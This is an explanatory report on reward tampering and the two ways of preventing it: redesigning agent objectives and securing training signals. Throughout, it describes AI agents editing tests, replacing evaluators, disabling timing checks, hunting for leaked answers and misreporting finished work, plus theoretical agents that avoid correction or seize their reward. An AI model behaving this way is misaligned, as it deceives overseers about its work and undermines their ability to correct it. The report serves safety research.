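# Preventing reward tampering in AI: redesigning the agent's objective or securing its training signal

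## What reward tampering is and the two ways of preventing it

Reward tampering happens when an AI system raises its own reward by interfering with whatever computes that reward, instead of by doing the task. It arises in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error and gives their attempts at a task a numerical score, called the reward. Most early examples were thought experiments or oddities from video games. The problem has since become practical because AI companies use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software, and the tests that score the software are sometimes files that the model can open and change.

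### How a reward shapes behavior

The *policy* is the part of the system that learns. It takes in the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. In a coding agent, the policy is a large language model, the history is the task description plus whatever the agent has read and run, and an action is the next stretch of text or the next command. During training, the policy attempts a task, a reward process turns the attempt into a number, and an update adjusts the policy's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers repeat this loop over many tasks.

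For code, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) gives the aim of training as maximizing

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

where $x$ is a programming problem from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a program that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes for it, and $R(x,y)$ is the reward. In words: find the parameters $\theta$ that make the average reward as high as possible. The reward comes from unit tests, small automatic checks that each run the program on some input and compare the result with the expected one. Under the conventional binary rule, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Under a pass-rate rule it earns the fraction of tests that it passes. A program that passes eight tests out of ten therefore earns 0 or 0.8. If the agent could delete the two failing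 tests, it would earn 1 under either rule.

The update uses only the reward number, so it makes a program that scored 1 more likely by the same mechanism whether the program solved the problem or used a trick.

The *reward process* is everything between the agent's actions and the reward it receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides it into a program that computes the reward, a mechanism that gathers the data the program needs, and in some cases a channel through which the user can update the program. For a coding agent, the reward process might include the test files, the script that runs them, a clock if speed matters, a second language model that reads the code, and the human ratings that model's judgments are based on. The *grader* is the part that assigns the score, and it can be a program, a model or a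 person. Researchers also call it a verifier when it checks a definite requirement, as a unit test does. The *environment* consists of the task, the files, the tools and any network access the agent has.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the *observed reward*, the number the reward process actually produces, from the *intended reward*, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind. In their running example, an agent pushes objects around a small grid, gaining a point for each diamond in a goal area and losing one for each rock. As long as the program counts the objects correctly, the two rewards are the same. If the agent can reach that program and make rocks count as diamonds, it can raise the observed reward without raising the intended reward.

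### An edited test and a weak test

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), for example, is a coding benchmark that puts the agent in a directory with four files: a problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases with their expected answers, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The agent can view, edit and run all four.

Suppose the agent fails to find an algorithm that passes the tests. It could change the test script to report success whatever the solution does, or replace the expected answers with its own wrong ones. Both are reward tampering, because the agent has altered the reward process so that the score no longer depends on whether the solution is correct.

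The agent could also leave the tests alone and write a solution that recognizes the inputs in the test file and returns the matching answers from a stored list. This solution would pass because the tests are too weak to distinguish a lookup table from an algorithm. This is *reward hacking*, which covers any way of getting unintended reward, but it is not tampering, because the agent exploits a loophole in the reward process without changing the process.

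Real cases sometimes combine tampering with other exploits. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3 model. On a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the function that evaluated its answers with one that always reported success, which is tampering by any definition. On another task, it had to write a fast numerical routine. Its code searched the running program's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the synchronization step that the grader needed to measure the running time. Copying the answer exploited a leak without changing the reward process, but disabling synchronization corrupted the grader's time measurement, so it counts as tampering with the grader's input.

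Editing a test file does not prove that an agent was tampering to raise its score, either. Gabor and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes deleted the test files after its solution had passed, probably because it had learned in training to clean up its own scratch files. They did not count this as hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, defines "test-oracle tampering" as changing whatever judges correctness, including tests, expected outputs and instructions to skip a test. In one of its examples, an agent noted an instruction not to modify the tests, then created its own test file to run. This does not change the score unless the grader also runs that file.

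How often agents tamper, compared with how often they exploit loopholes, depends heavily on the set-up. Gabor and colleagues ran three commercial coding agents on 145 well-posed problems. The agents hard-coded answers in at most 2.1% of cases and modified the tests (not counting deletions) in at most 0.7%. On nine further problems, where the tests reject some valid answers, each agent hard-coded between two and four and none edited the tests. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found the reverse in *RewardHackingAgents*. They asked agents running on two open models to improve a machine-learning program's score, and the agents tried to change the evaluation code in about half of the runs. The agents never read the held-out test data during training, although in some conditions they could have. Neither result gives a general rate for agents in practice.

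Usage of the terms also varies. Everitt and colleagues do not count gaming a reward function as tampering. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, treat gaming and tampering as two sources of reward hacking, as this report does. METR applies "reward hacking" to any cheating on a task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reward tampering among the synonyms and related terms for reward hacking, but give it a separate entry in their taxonomy, next to rewriting tests. People also disagree about what makes a solution a cheat. In November 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, took the view that a test's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

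The distinction between gaming and tampering matters because the remedies differ. Leike and colleagues pointed out that a more accurate reward model could in principle fix gaming, while tampering might require stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the human feedback.

### Where a developer can intervene

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. An agent that can edit the test script, and whose reward depends on what that script reports, therefore has an instrumental goal to tamper with the script. The term describes an incentive in the set-up, not a desire in the model. The policy doesn't have to reason its way to the edit either, because if one attempt in thousands makes the edit by chance, the training update will reinforce it.

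A developer can try to prevent reward tampering by changing the agent's objective, its surroundings or the dispositions of the trained policy.

Changing the *objective* leaves the agent able to edit the test script but removes the gain from doing so. In one version, the agent judges the future results of its plans by the current tests, so planning to rewrite the tests later doesn't raise the score it optimizes.

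Changing the *surroundings*, meaning the grader and the environment, leaves the objective as it is and blocks the route to tampering. The developer keeps the official tests on a separate machine and scores the solution there, whatever the agent has done to its own copy. For a single coding task, the result is much the same as changing the objective, since the original tests decide the score either way. But a separate copy works only as long as the agent cannot reach it, and an agent that found a way onto the other machine would have a strong incentive to use it. Under the changed objective, if the design works as intended, the agent would gain nothing from that access.

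Changing the policy's *dispositions*, its stable tendencies across situations, can leave both the opportunity and the incentive to tamper unchanged. Developers try to train a model that could edit the test but doesn't, and that instead reports that it has no solution or that a test looks wrong. One method uses a monitor that reads each attempt and takes reward away when it detects cheating, but Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Such a penalty also changes the reward process, so the line between changing the model's surroundings and changing its dispositions is not sharp.

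Still, a model can be disposed to cheat even when its environment is secure. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model went looking for it anyway. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the underlying storage of the version-control system, then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. Some models showed this disposition more strongly than others. Gui explains that the models had picked up the habit in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, and it would mean that poorly secured training environments produce bad dispositions later, but we can't tell where models learned the habit by observing them only after training.

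Dispositions also matter because the model keeps them in ordinary use, where there may be no grader to secure. METR points out that a model gets no training reward for its score on METR's tests, so cheating on them is evidence of what the model learned earlier. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a working session, outside training, in which an agent had to update a set of tests. The agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete.

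The weak test needs different remedies from the edited one. Judging plans by the current tests does not help, because those tests already reward a lookup table. Moving the tests to another machine does not help much if the agent keeps a readable copy. The developer has to improve the tests, for instance by scoring on cases that the agent has never seen. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's cases, up to ten, but some solutions still passed every case without solving the problem in general. A dependable disposition against cheating would address both problems, if developers knew how to produce one.

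### The question of priority

Two research programmes have formed around these points of intervention. One comes from the theory of agents and designs objectives and learning rules under which an agent gains nothing by tampering. The other, *training-signal hygiene*, secures the graders and environments that developers use to train language-model agents, and trains the agents not to cheat.

A developer can use both approaches, so the question of priority is where an additional researcher or grant would do the most good. That need not be the programme that has achieved more, or the one whose loss would hurt the field more. Securing a grader could be indispensable and still be a poor use of an outside researcher's time if the companies that train the models would do the work anyway. METR notes that these companies have some incentive to do it, since cheating makes a product worse. A subject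 may also have few researchers either because it is neglected or because it has stopped yielding results.

The answer may also depend on which systems the effort is for. Everitt and colleagues wanted designs that remain sound however capable the agent becomes, and Leike and colleagues wrote that any solution that doesn't scale with the agents "can only serve as a stopgap". But a stopgap can be very useful to people who use current systems, and a design for a far more capable agent may not help a model being trained now.

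Today's systems are also changing. In 2018 Leike and colleagues called the known examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" and thought that good software design might be enough to deal with them. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues still judged that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. By June 2025 METR had found that o3 hacked the reward in every run of one research-engineering task, and in 0.7% of runs across a broader set of tasks. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) found that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, while the evidence on whether they cheat more often is mixed. Anyone arguing for either programme therefore has to specify how capable an agent they have in mind and how soon they expect developers to be training one.

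## The case for changing what the agent optimizes

Everitt and colleagues asked whether people could get an agent of any capability to do what they intend, or whether a capable enough agent would always find a shortcut to its reward. Their answer is that it depends on what the agent optimizes, and the argument has five steps:

1. To judge whether an agent has done a real-world task of any difficulty, a designer needs a complicated reward process.
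2. The agent may be able to influence that process in ways the designer did not intend.
3. If such influence would raise the observed reward, an agent that maximizes observed reward has an instrumental goal to exert it.
4. Isolating or encrypting the reward process leaves this goal in place, and a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses.
5. If the agent's objective gives it nothing to gain from tampering, it has no reason to look for a way around, however capable it becomes.

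The first three steps are hard to dispute for an agent that actually maximizes its observed reward. Even an agent that can only press buttons on a game controller may be able to access the program that scores it. In some versions of *Super Mario World*, a particular sequence of moves lets the player run arbitrary code, and a capable agent could use this to set its own score.

The step about isolation is a prediction. Everitt and colleagues "do not expect such solutions to scale indefinitely with agent capabilities", but they don't prove this or estimate how capable an agent would have to be to defeat isolation. Their prediction would still be correct if a defense held for decades before failing.

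Their paper tries to establish the last step, which other theorists had also found attractive. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), consider AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement-learning agent, with a reward that comes from a button a person presses. The agent would do better by taking control of the button than by working out what the person wants. This is *wireheading*, an older name for tampering with one's own reward. Laboratory rats that could stimulate their own pleasure centers with a button pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat. Designers can try many ways of stopping an advanced agent from wireheading, Demski and Garrabrant write, "but the agent keeps working against each one". They find that the problem vanishes if the agent instead applies a utility function of its own to what it observes, as Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011.

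Such a design would also be easier to trust. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* argues that a clear principle, with an exact statement of the problem it solves, means that "we don't have to guess which agents are safe". More recently, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) concluded that wireheading calls for architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them, though a perfectly isolated grader would also meet that description.

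### When an agent has reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams* to show that a design removes the gain from tampering. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximizes, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one shape to another means the first can affect the second, and effects travel only along the arrows. An agent can therefore have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

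An agent's reward function may change while the agent works. At time $t$, the world is in state $S_t$, the agent takes action $A_t$, and the reward function has settings $\Theta_t$, so the observed reward is $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. Two short causal paths lead from the first action to the next reward. Along $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, the agent changes the world and earns reward for the result, which is what the designer wants. Along $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, it changes how the reward function scores the world. If a design removes every path that runs through these settings, the agent gains nothing by changing them.

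A path in a diagram does not prove that the agent has an instrumental goal. If the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, for example, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. The diagrams can still rule out an instrumental goal, without any assumption about how intelligent the agent is.

Everitt and colleagues add a changeable reward function to their grid of rocks and diamonds. Two settings determine the points for each object in the goal area:

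$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each setting is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. When the agent steps on that tile, the setting flips. Both settings start out wrong, so rocks earn a point and diamonds lose one. A user on another tile corrects both settings if the agent passes. The designer is counting on the agent not to walk around the user or step on either setting's tile.

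A standard agent changes both settings to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it would score 2 under its own settings, but 0 under either the initial or the corrected ones.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

At time $k$, a standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

where $m$ is the last time step. Each future state earns whatever the reward function of that moment pays for it. Under current-reward-function optimization, the agent instead maximizes

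$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

This objective differs from the previous one in only one subscript. The agent still predicts the states that each plan would lead to, but it scores all of them with the reward function it has when it makes the decision. Rewriting the function later therefore doesn't in itself raise a plan's score. The agent can't alter $\Theta_k$ either, because it was set before the decision. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this method in 2007 for Gödel machines, theoretical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function.

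An agent that works this way can undo its own earlier work. It might push rocks into the goal area, receive the user's correction, and then push them back out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of handling such reversals, and the choice between them determines whether the agent accepts correction.

The first is to let the agent plan around future changes to its reward function. In the gridworld, this change-considering agent starts with a function that rewards rocks. If it passes the user, it will later gather diamonds, which its present function scores as a loss. Its best plan is to walk around the user, leave both settings alone and gather rocks. In the diagram, the incentive runs through the agent's own later behavior. The first action affects the next reward function, which affects the next action, which affects the state that the present function scores.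 Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would protect their goals for this reason.

The change-considering agent never edits its reward function, but it still avoids the person who would correct it. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, this is also tampering, because the agent breaks a condition the designer was counting on. So changing which reward function the agent optimizes is not enough to make it safe to correct.

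The other option is to make the agent ignore future changes to its reward function. This change-ignoring agent chooses each action as if it would always optimize its present reward function, even though its later actions will follow whatever function it has by then. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same idea in 2016 to make agents indifferent to interruption. In the gridworld, the agent doesn't touch the settings or avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. However, it has no incentive to seek correction, and is corrected only because its route leads past the user.

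These results depend on assumptions about the reward function:

- It is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or agents could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- It is *state-based*, meaning that the reward for a future moment depends on the state of the world then and not on which reward function is installed. A function that paid the agent for having a particular function later would give it a reason to install that one.
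- It is *uninformative*, meaning that it tells the agent nothing about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it because the user's reaction would reveal something useful.

For the change-considering agent, all three assumptions are needed to ensure that its only possible instrumental goal toward the reward function is to preserve it. The change-ignoring agent needs only the first two, because it plans as if it would never observe its later reward functions. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy the assumptions, and they recommend judging case by case how much a violation matters.

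The designs work for an agent of any capability if their assumptions hold, but the agent's capability may affect whether they hold. For example, if a company stores the reward function on its computers, and engineers inspect it and make decisions based on what they find, the reward function is not private. An agent that understood the engineers well would be better placed to exploit that.

An agent that protects its reward function from accidental changes also protects it from changes by the user, so choosing between the two designs involves a trade-off. The change-ignoring agent can be simpler to program because it need not predict how a new reward function would alter its behavior. However, it optimizes for a future that may never happen, which can limit how developers train it.

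Some ordinary learning algorithms may already be change-ignoring or change-considering. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, even if it does something else, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that this may make it naturally change-ignoring. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be naturally change-considering. According to a summary of Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), some standard agents may also ignore the possibility that a person will override their actions. That work concerns changes to actions, so it is only indirect evidence about changes to reward functions.

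### Learning what the user intended

A change-ignoring agent accepts corrections but cannot prepare for them. If the user is likely to change the task tomorrow, the agent may do something today that makes the new task harder. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that plan for what they will learn about their task but cannot influence what that task is.

In *direct learning*, the agent tries to optimize the intended reward function, $\Theta_*$, without ever observing it. It begins with a probability for each function the user might have in mind and treats what the user says or does as evidence. The agent cannot tamper with $\Theta_*$, because nothing it does changes what the user intended. It might still influence the evidence. But the evidence affects future rewards only by informing the agent's later actions, so the agent's only possible instrumental goal is to make the evidence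 more informative. The three assumptions apply to the user's data instead of the reward function.

In the gridworld, a direct learning agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal, and gathers them. If the grid had an untrustworthy source, the agent would not change its estimate based on what it learned there.

This good behavior depends on the agent knowing which sources to trust. The designer must supply a rule for how likely each piece of data is under each possible intention, and the agent cannot learn this rule from experience because it never sees the intention. One proposal is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally toward the goal, but data that the agent has corrupted may not fit that assumption. If the rule is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

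The *counterfactual* design does not need such a rule. The designer chooses a safe policy that would have little influence on the user, and the agent optimizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed that policy. In the gridworld, an agent following the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Manipulating the actual user would not help it, because that would not change the reward function that would have resulted under the safe policy. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

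Both kinds of learning agent can have an incentive to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues admit that this could go badly, as an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. Both can also require a lot of computation. As a safeguard, a designer could build an agent that learns in one of these ways but ignores future changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could then replace the process, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

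| Design | Scores future states by | Possible incentive toward the reward function or its data | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | The reward function of each later moment | Change the function | None |
| Change-considering | The present reward function | Preserve the function | Private, state-based, uninformative |
| Change-ignoring | The present reward function | None | Private, state-based |
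| Direct learning | The intended function, inferred from the user's data | Make the data more informative | All three, applied to the data |
| Counterfactual | The function that a safe policy would have led to | Learn more about that function | Private, state-based, uninformative |

### When the agent can fool its sensors

An agent with no reason to change its reward function may still have reason to feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. The reward function is unchanged and works correctly on the data it receives.

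They model this problem in a second gridworld, where the agent can see only four nearby tiles. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. A standard agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

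One solution is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If a fixed way of acting reliably performs the task, the designer can reward the agent only if it has acted that way. In this gridworld, the agent would get the reward only if it took one step up, stepped to the right and then stopped. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but a designer who knew the right moves in advance would usually find it easier to program them directly.

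*Belief-based rewards*, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, are more practical. An agent that plans ahead needs an internal summary of what it believes about the world. The designer applies the reward function to this summary instead of to the camera image. A fake diamond on the lens then gets the agent no reward, as long as the agent knows it is fake.

The agent could still gain from corrupting its own beliefs, so the design has to remove that incentive too. Everitt and colleagues use the same method as before, having the agent judge future situations with its present model of the world and ignore later changes to the model. If the model is private and the reward function is fixed, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model. An agent that planned around such changes might have a reason to preserve its model, even against training that would make it more accurate.

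In the second gridworld, the agent's first views are accurate, and it can clear its vision by trying to add a fifth fake object. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps it predict what it will see later, so training it to predict observations encourages it to represent them in its beliefs. For an agent with such beliefs, there is a belief-based reward function that encourages the intended task. But someone still has to find that function, and it has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Two models can represent the same belief differently. One might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first model would encourage the opposite behavior in an agent with the second.

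If the reward function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can game it by arriving at those beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant raise the related concern that agents applying a learned utility function could return to wireheading if the function recognizes objects only reasonably well on average. Typical actions might be harmless, but the options that score extremely well tend to exploit the function's errors. So how well these designs prevent tampering depends partly on the quality of the reward function.

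An agent can combine these designs by using belief-based rewards and optimizing its current reward function while ignoring that the function may change. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, such an agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with the function or its inputs.

### What a reward cannot tell the agent

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a different reason to expect tampering from an agent that has to learn its goal from rewards. It argues that such an agent cannot determine from any observation whether its goal is the reward itself or what the reward stands for.

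Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in The Decoder with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. From experience, the agent can form the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box, or that it equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, so the agent's past rewards fit both hypotheses equally well.

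The agent can test whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the two. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the hypothesis that reward follows the box. From then on, an agent that maximizes reward will try to control what the camera sees. The number on the box was always an accurate measure of how good the world is, so a better measure would not have prevented this.

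The conclusion depends on several assumptions, most of which Cohen sets out in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent has to be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It has to plan rationally under uncertainty, including by running experiments when the information is worth what it gives up to get it. It must not begin with a strong bias toward the hypothesis the designer prefers, and it must give up little by running the experiment. To conclude that the agent would threaten human survival, Cohen and Hutter also assume that it could gain enough power and would defeat the people who tried to stop it. They argue that it could always use more energy to protect the camera, and so would compete with people for all of it.

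Cohen does not think these assumptions hold for every agent. For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer that simulates chess games and records the results. The program would have little reason to take the second hypothesis seriously, and it would be hard to test by making chess moves. The argument is stronger for agents whose work already requires them to understand computers, cameras and people.

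Cohen's interviewers suggested something like showing the agent some tampered rewards during training and telling it that they do not count. He answered that the designer would need a signal for "this does not count", such as a button. The agent could then suppose that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button, which would again fit all the evidence. He acknowledged that enough such complications might make that hypothesis too unwieldy for an agent to consider, and said he would like people to investigate the idea.

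The main objection is that a trained policy may not pursue reward at all, but something else or nothing in particular. Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without reasoning about reward. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each, has to use the first few rounds to work out what earns reward and the rest to get it. This argument is convincing for agents that must learn what counts as success from rewards they observe while they work, but less convincing for a coding agent that receives its task in words and sees no reward until the task is over, if at all.

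The magic box shows how much the designer has to provide in the designs of Everitt and colleagues. An agent that optimizes its present reward function does not have to guess what the reward stands for, because it has the function and can apply it to any future it imagines. It could not do this with the magic box, which reports only on the world as it is, so the designer would have to supply a program that does the box's job. A direct learning agent doesn't need that program, but it does need the designer's rule for interpreting the user's data, and the rule must treat the data as evidence of what the user wants, not as the goal itself. In both cases the designer settles the ambiguity in advance, because the agent could not settle it by observation.

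Cohen and colleagues discuss other ways to avoid reward tampering, including myopia, imitating people, risk aversion and inferring goals from human behavior, but have concerns about each. Cohen has also designed an agent that does not satisfy the assumption about rational experimentation. He thinks normal progress in reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce such an agent unless someone tries to build one.

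### What the designs leave open

Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that learn while deployed, in the same environment that produces their rewards. They expect many of the results to carry over in some form to agents that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they do not work this out. They also assume a single fixed task and clearly defined actions and observations, and do not consider side effects.

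A more serious limit is that they consider only *outer alignment*, which concerns the objective a developer uses for training. Their proofs apply to an agent that optimizes the stated objective, but do not show that training a neural network on that objective would produce such an agent. In 2021 the authors named practical, scalable algorithms and experimental tests as the next step. Some of them had already begun that work with decoupled approval, in which the agent learns from feedback on an action sampled separately from the one it takes.

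Finally, the designs stop an agent from corrupting its reward function but do not supply a good one. How much that matters depends on what happens when a very capable agent faithfully optimizes a flawed objective, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies mathematically. In the paper's model, a designer gives the agent a proxy reward function $\hat{r}$ that only approximates the true one, $r^*$. Both functions score outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. The agent learns how the world works, then chooses the best policy according to $\hat{r}$.

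They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is the value of the best policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. A robot running an untrained network, for instance, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The other is the value of the outcome when a highly capable agent optimizes an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be much worse. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. Their first theorem states that, to stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward function:

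$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. $\bar{V}$ and $\bar{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the best goal chosen without any information. The last factor measures how far apart two weighted coins are, where the first comes up heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the second with probability $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$. The requirement grows when specific outcomes are hard to bring about, because the designer has to specify which of many alternatives would also be acceptable. It also grows when good outcomes are rare.

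If the threshold is 0.5, $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$ is 0.001, and $p$ is one in a billion, the last factor is about 4 bits and the designer has to convey at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of human feedback, but collecting it might be feasible. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger, at millions or billions of terabytes, because they think describing even one safe outcome could take terabytes. The formula would give such a figure only if arbitrary goals led to good outcomes astronomically rarely, which the theorem does not establish.

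It also assumes that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other, so the agent cannot learn by generalizing. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes that share the same reward, but the agent still cannot generalize from one group to another. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to future work. They also don't settle whether a model trained by reinforcement learning and deployed with fixed parameters would behave as if it were optimizing such an objective.

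Within its assumptions, the result shows that preventing tampering is not enough, because the agent in the theorem causes a catastrophe by optimizing too well a reward function that it cannot change. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulation tests. It games this reward by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces the number of outages but risks a much larger blackout. It then tampers with the simulator so that the code still passes. An objective-level design that removed the incentive to tamper would mean the code had to pass the original tests, which would help to the extent that those tests could detect the danger.

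The third theorem shows that if the designer limits how hard the agent optimizes, even a proxy that carries very little information can improve on the uninformed baseline, under a mild condition. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original behavior during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early. But this limits what the agent can achieve, and the objective-level designs were appealing because they would not require such a limit.

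Marklund and colleagues also suggest that the designer could keep correcting the objective while the agent works. Their theorems do not cover this case, because they apply only when the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world. Ongoing correction would make it less important to get the reward function right at the start, but it would bring back the problem from the first gridworld. An agent that expects corrections may have reason to avoid or influence them, unless its objective, like the change-ignoring agent's, gives it nothing to gain from doing so.

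## Objective-level designs tested in neural networks

Researchers also tested objective-level designs in real training runs, because proofs about an ideal agent don't show how a trained neural network will behave. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues reported what they believe was the first such test for tampering. In 2025, another team at Google DeepMind tested a related method, MONA, on language models.

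Both methods train the agent on *approval*, a supervisor's score for how good an action is overall, including its likely consequences. Because the score covers those consequences, the developer can use myopic optimization, which trains each step only on its own feedback and not on later reward. An agent trained this way gains nothing by tampering now to score better later, but it can still gain from an action that immediately corrupts its own score.

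### Taking one action and asking about another

Uesato and colleagues begin with a safe but impractical procedure. Before each step, the agent describes the action it proposes, and a person scores it. Because the person gives the score before the agent acts, even an action that tampers with the scoring cannot change its own score. The procedure is impractical because the agent has to wait for a person at every step.

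Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state $s$.
2. It samples an action $a$ from its policy. Separately, it samples a query $k$ from the same policy.
3. It takes the action $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
4. The supervisor scores the query, not the action. The true score is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent receives a score $\tilde d$ that its action may have corrupted.
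5. The update makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the score:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and the last term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make $k$ more likely. If the agent always asked about the action it took, this would be a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

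Suppose that tampering adds the same amount to the score whatever the query is, so that $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$. The expected update then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$$

The second part can be written as a product because the corruption depends on the action, and the agent sampled the action and the query independently. The product's last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible queries always sum to 1. Changes that make some queries more likely must make others less likely, and these cancel on average. This leaves the update the agent would have received if nothing had corrupted the score.

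In an example from the paper's appendix, an agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. Suppose the policy currently tampers 10% of the time. An agent that receives scores for its own actions gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, the extra 10 points arrive on 10% of steps, whichever action the query is about, which adds 1 to the average score of both. Queries about working then average 2 and queries about tampering average 1, so the difference between them still matches the supervisor's true approval.

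Now suppose the extra points reach only queries about tampering, which could happen if the action persuaded the supervisor that tampering is a good idea. Queries about working average 1 point. Queries about tampering also average 1, because the policy tampers a tenth of the time and they get 10 points when it does. If the policy tampered 5% of the time, they would average 0.5 and training would make tampering rarer, but at 20% they would average 2 and training would make it more common. The protection therefore depends on how often the agent tampers initially.

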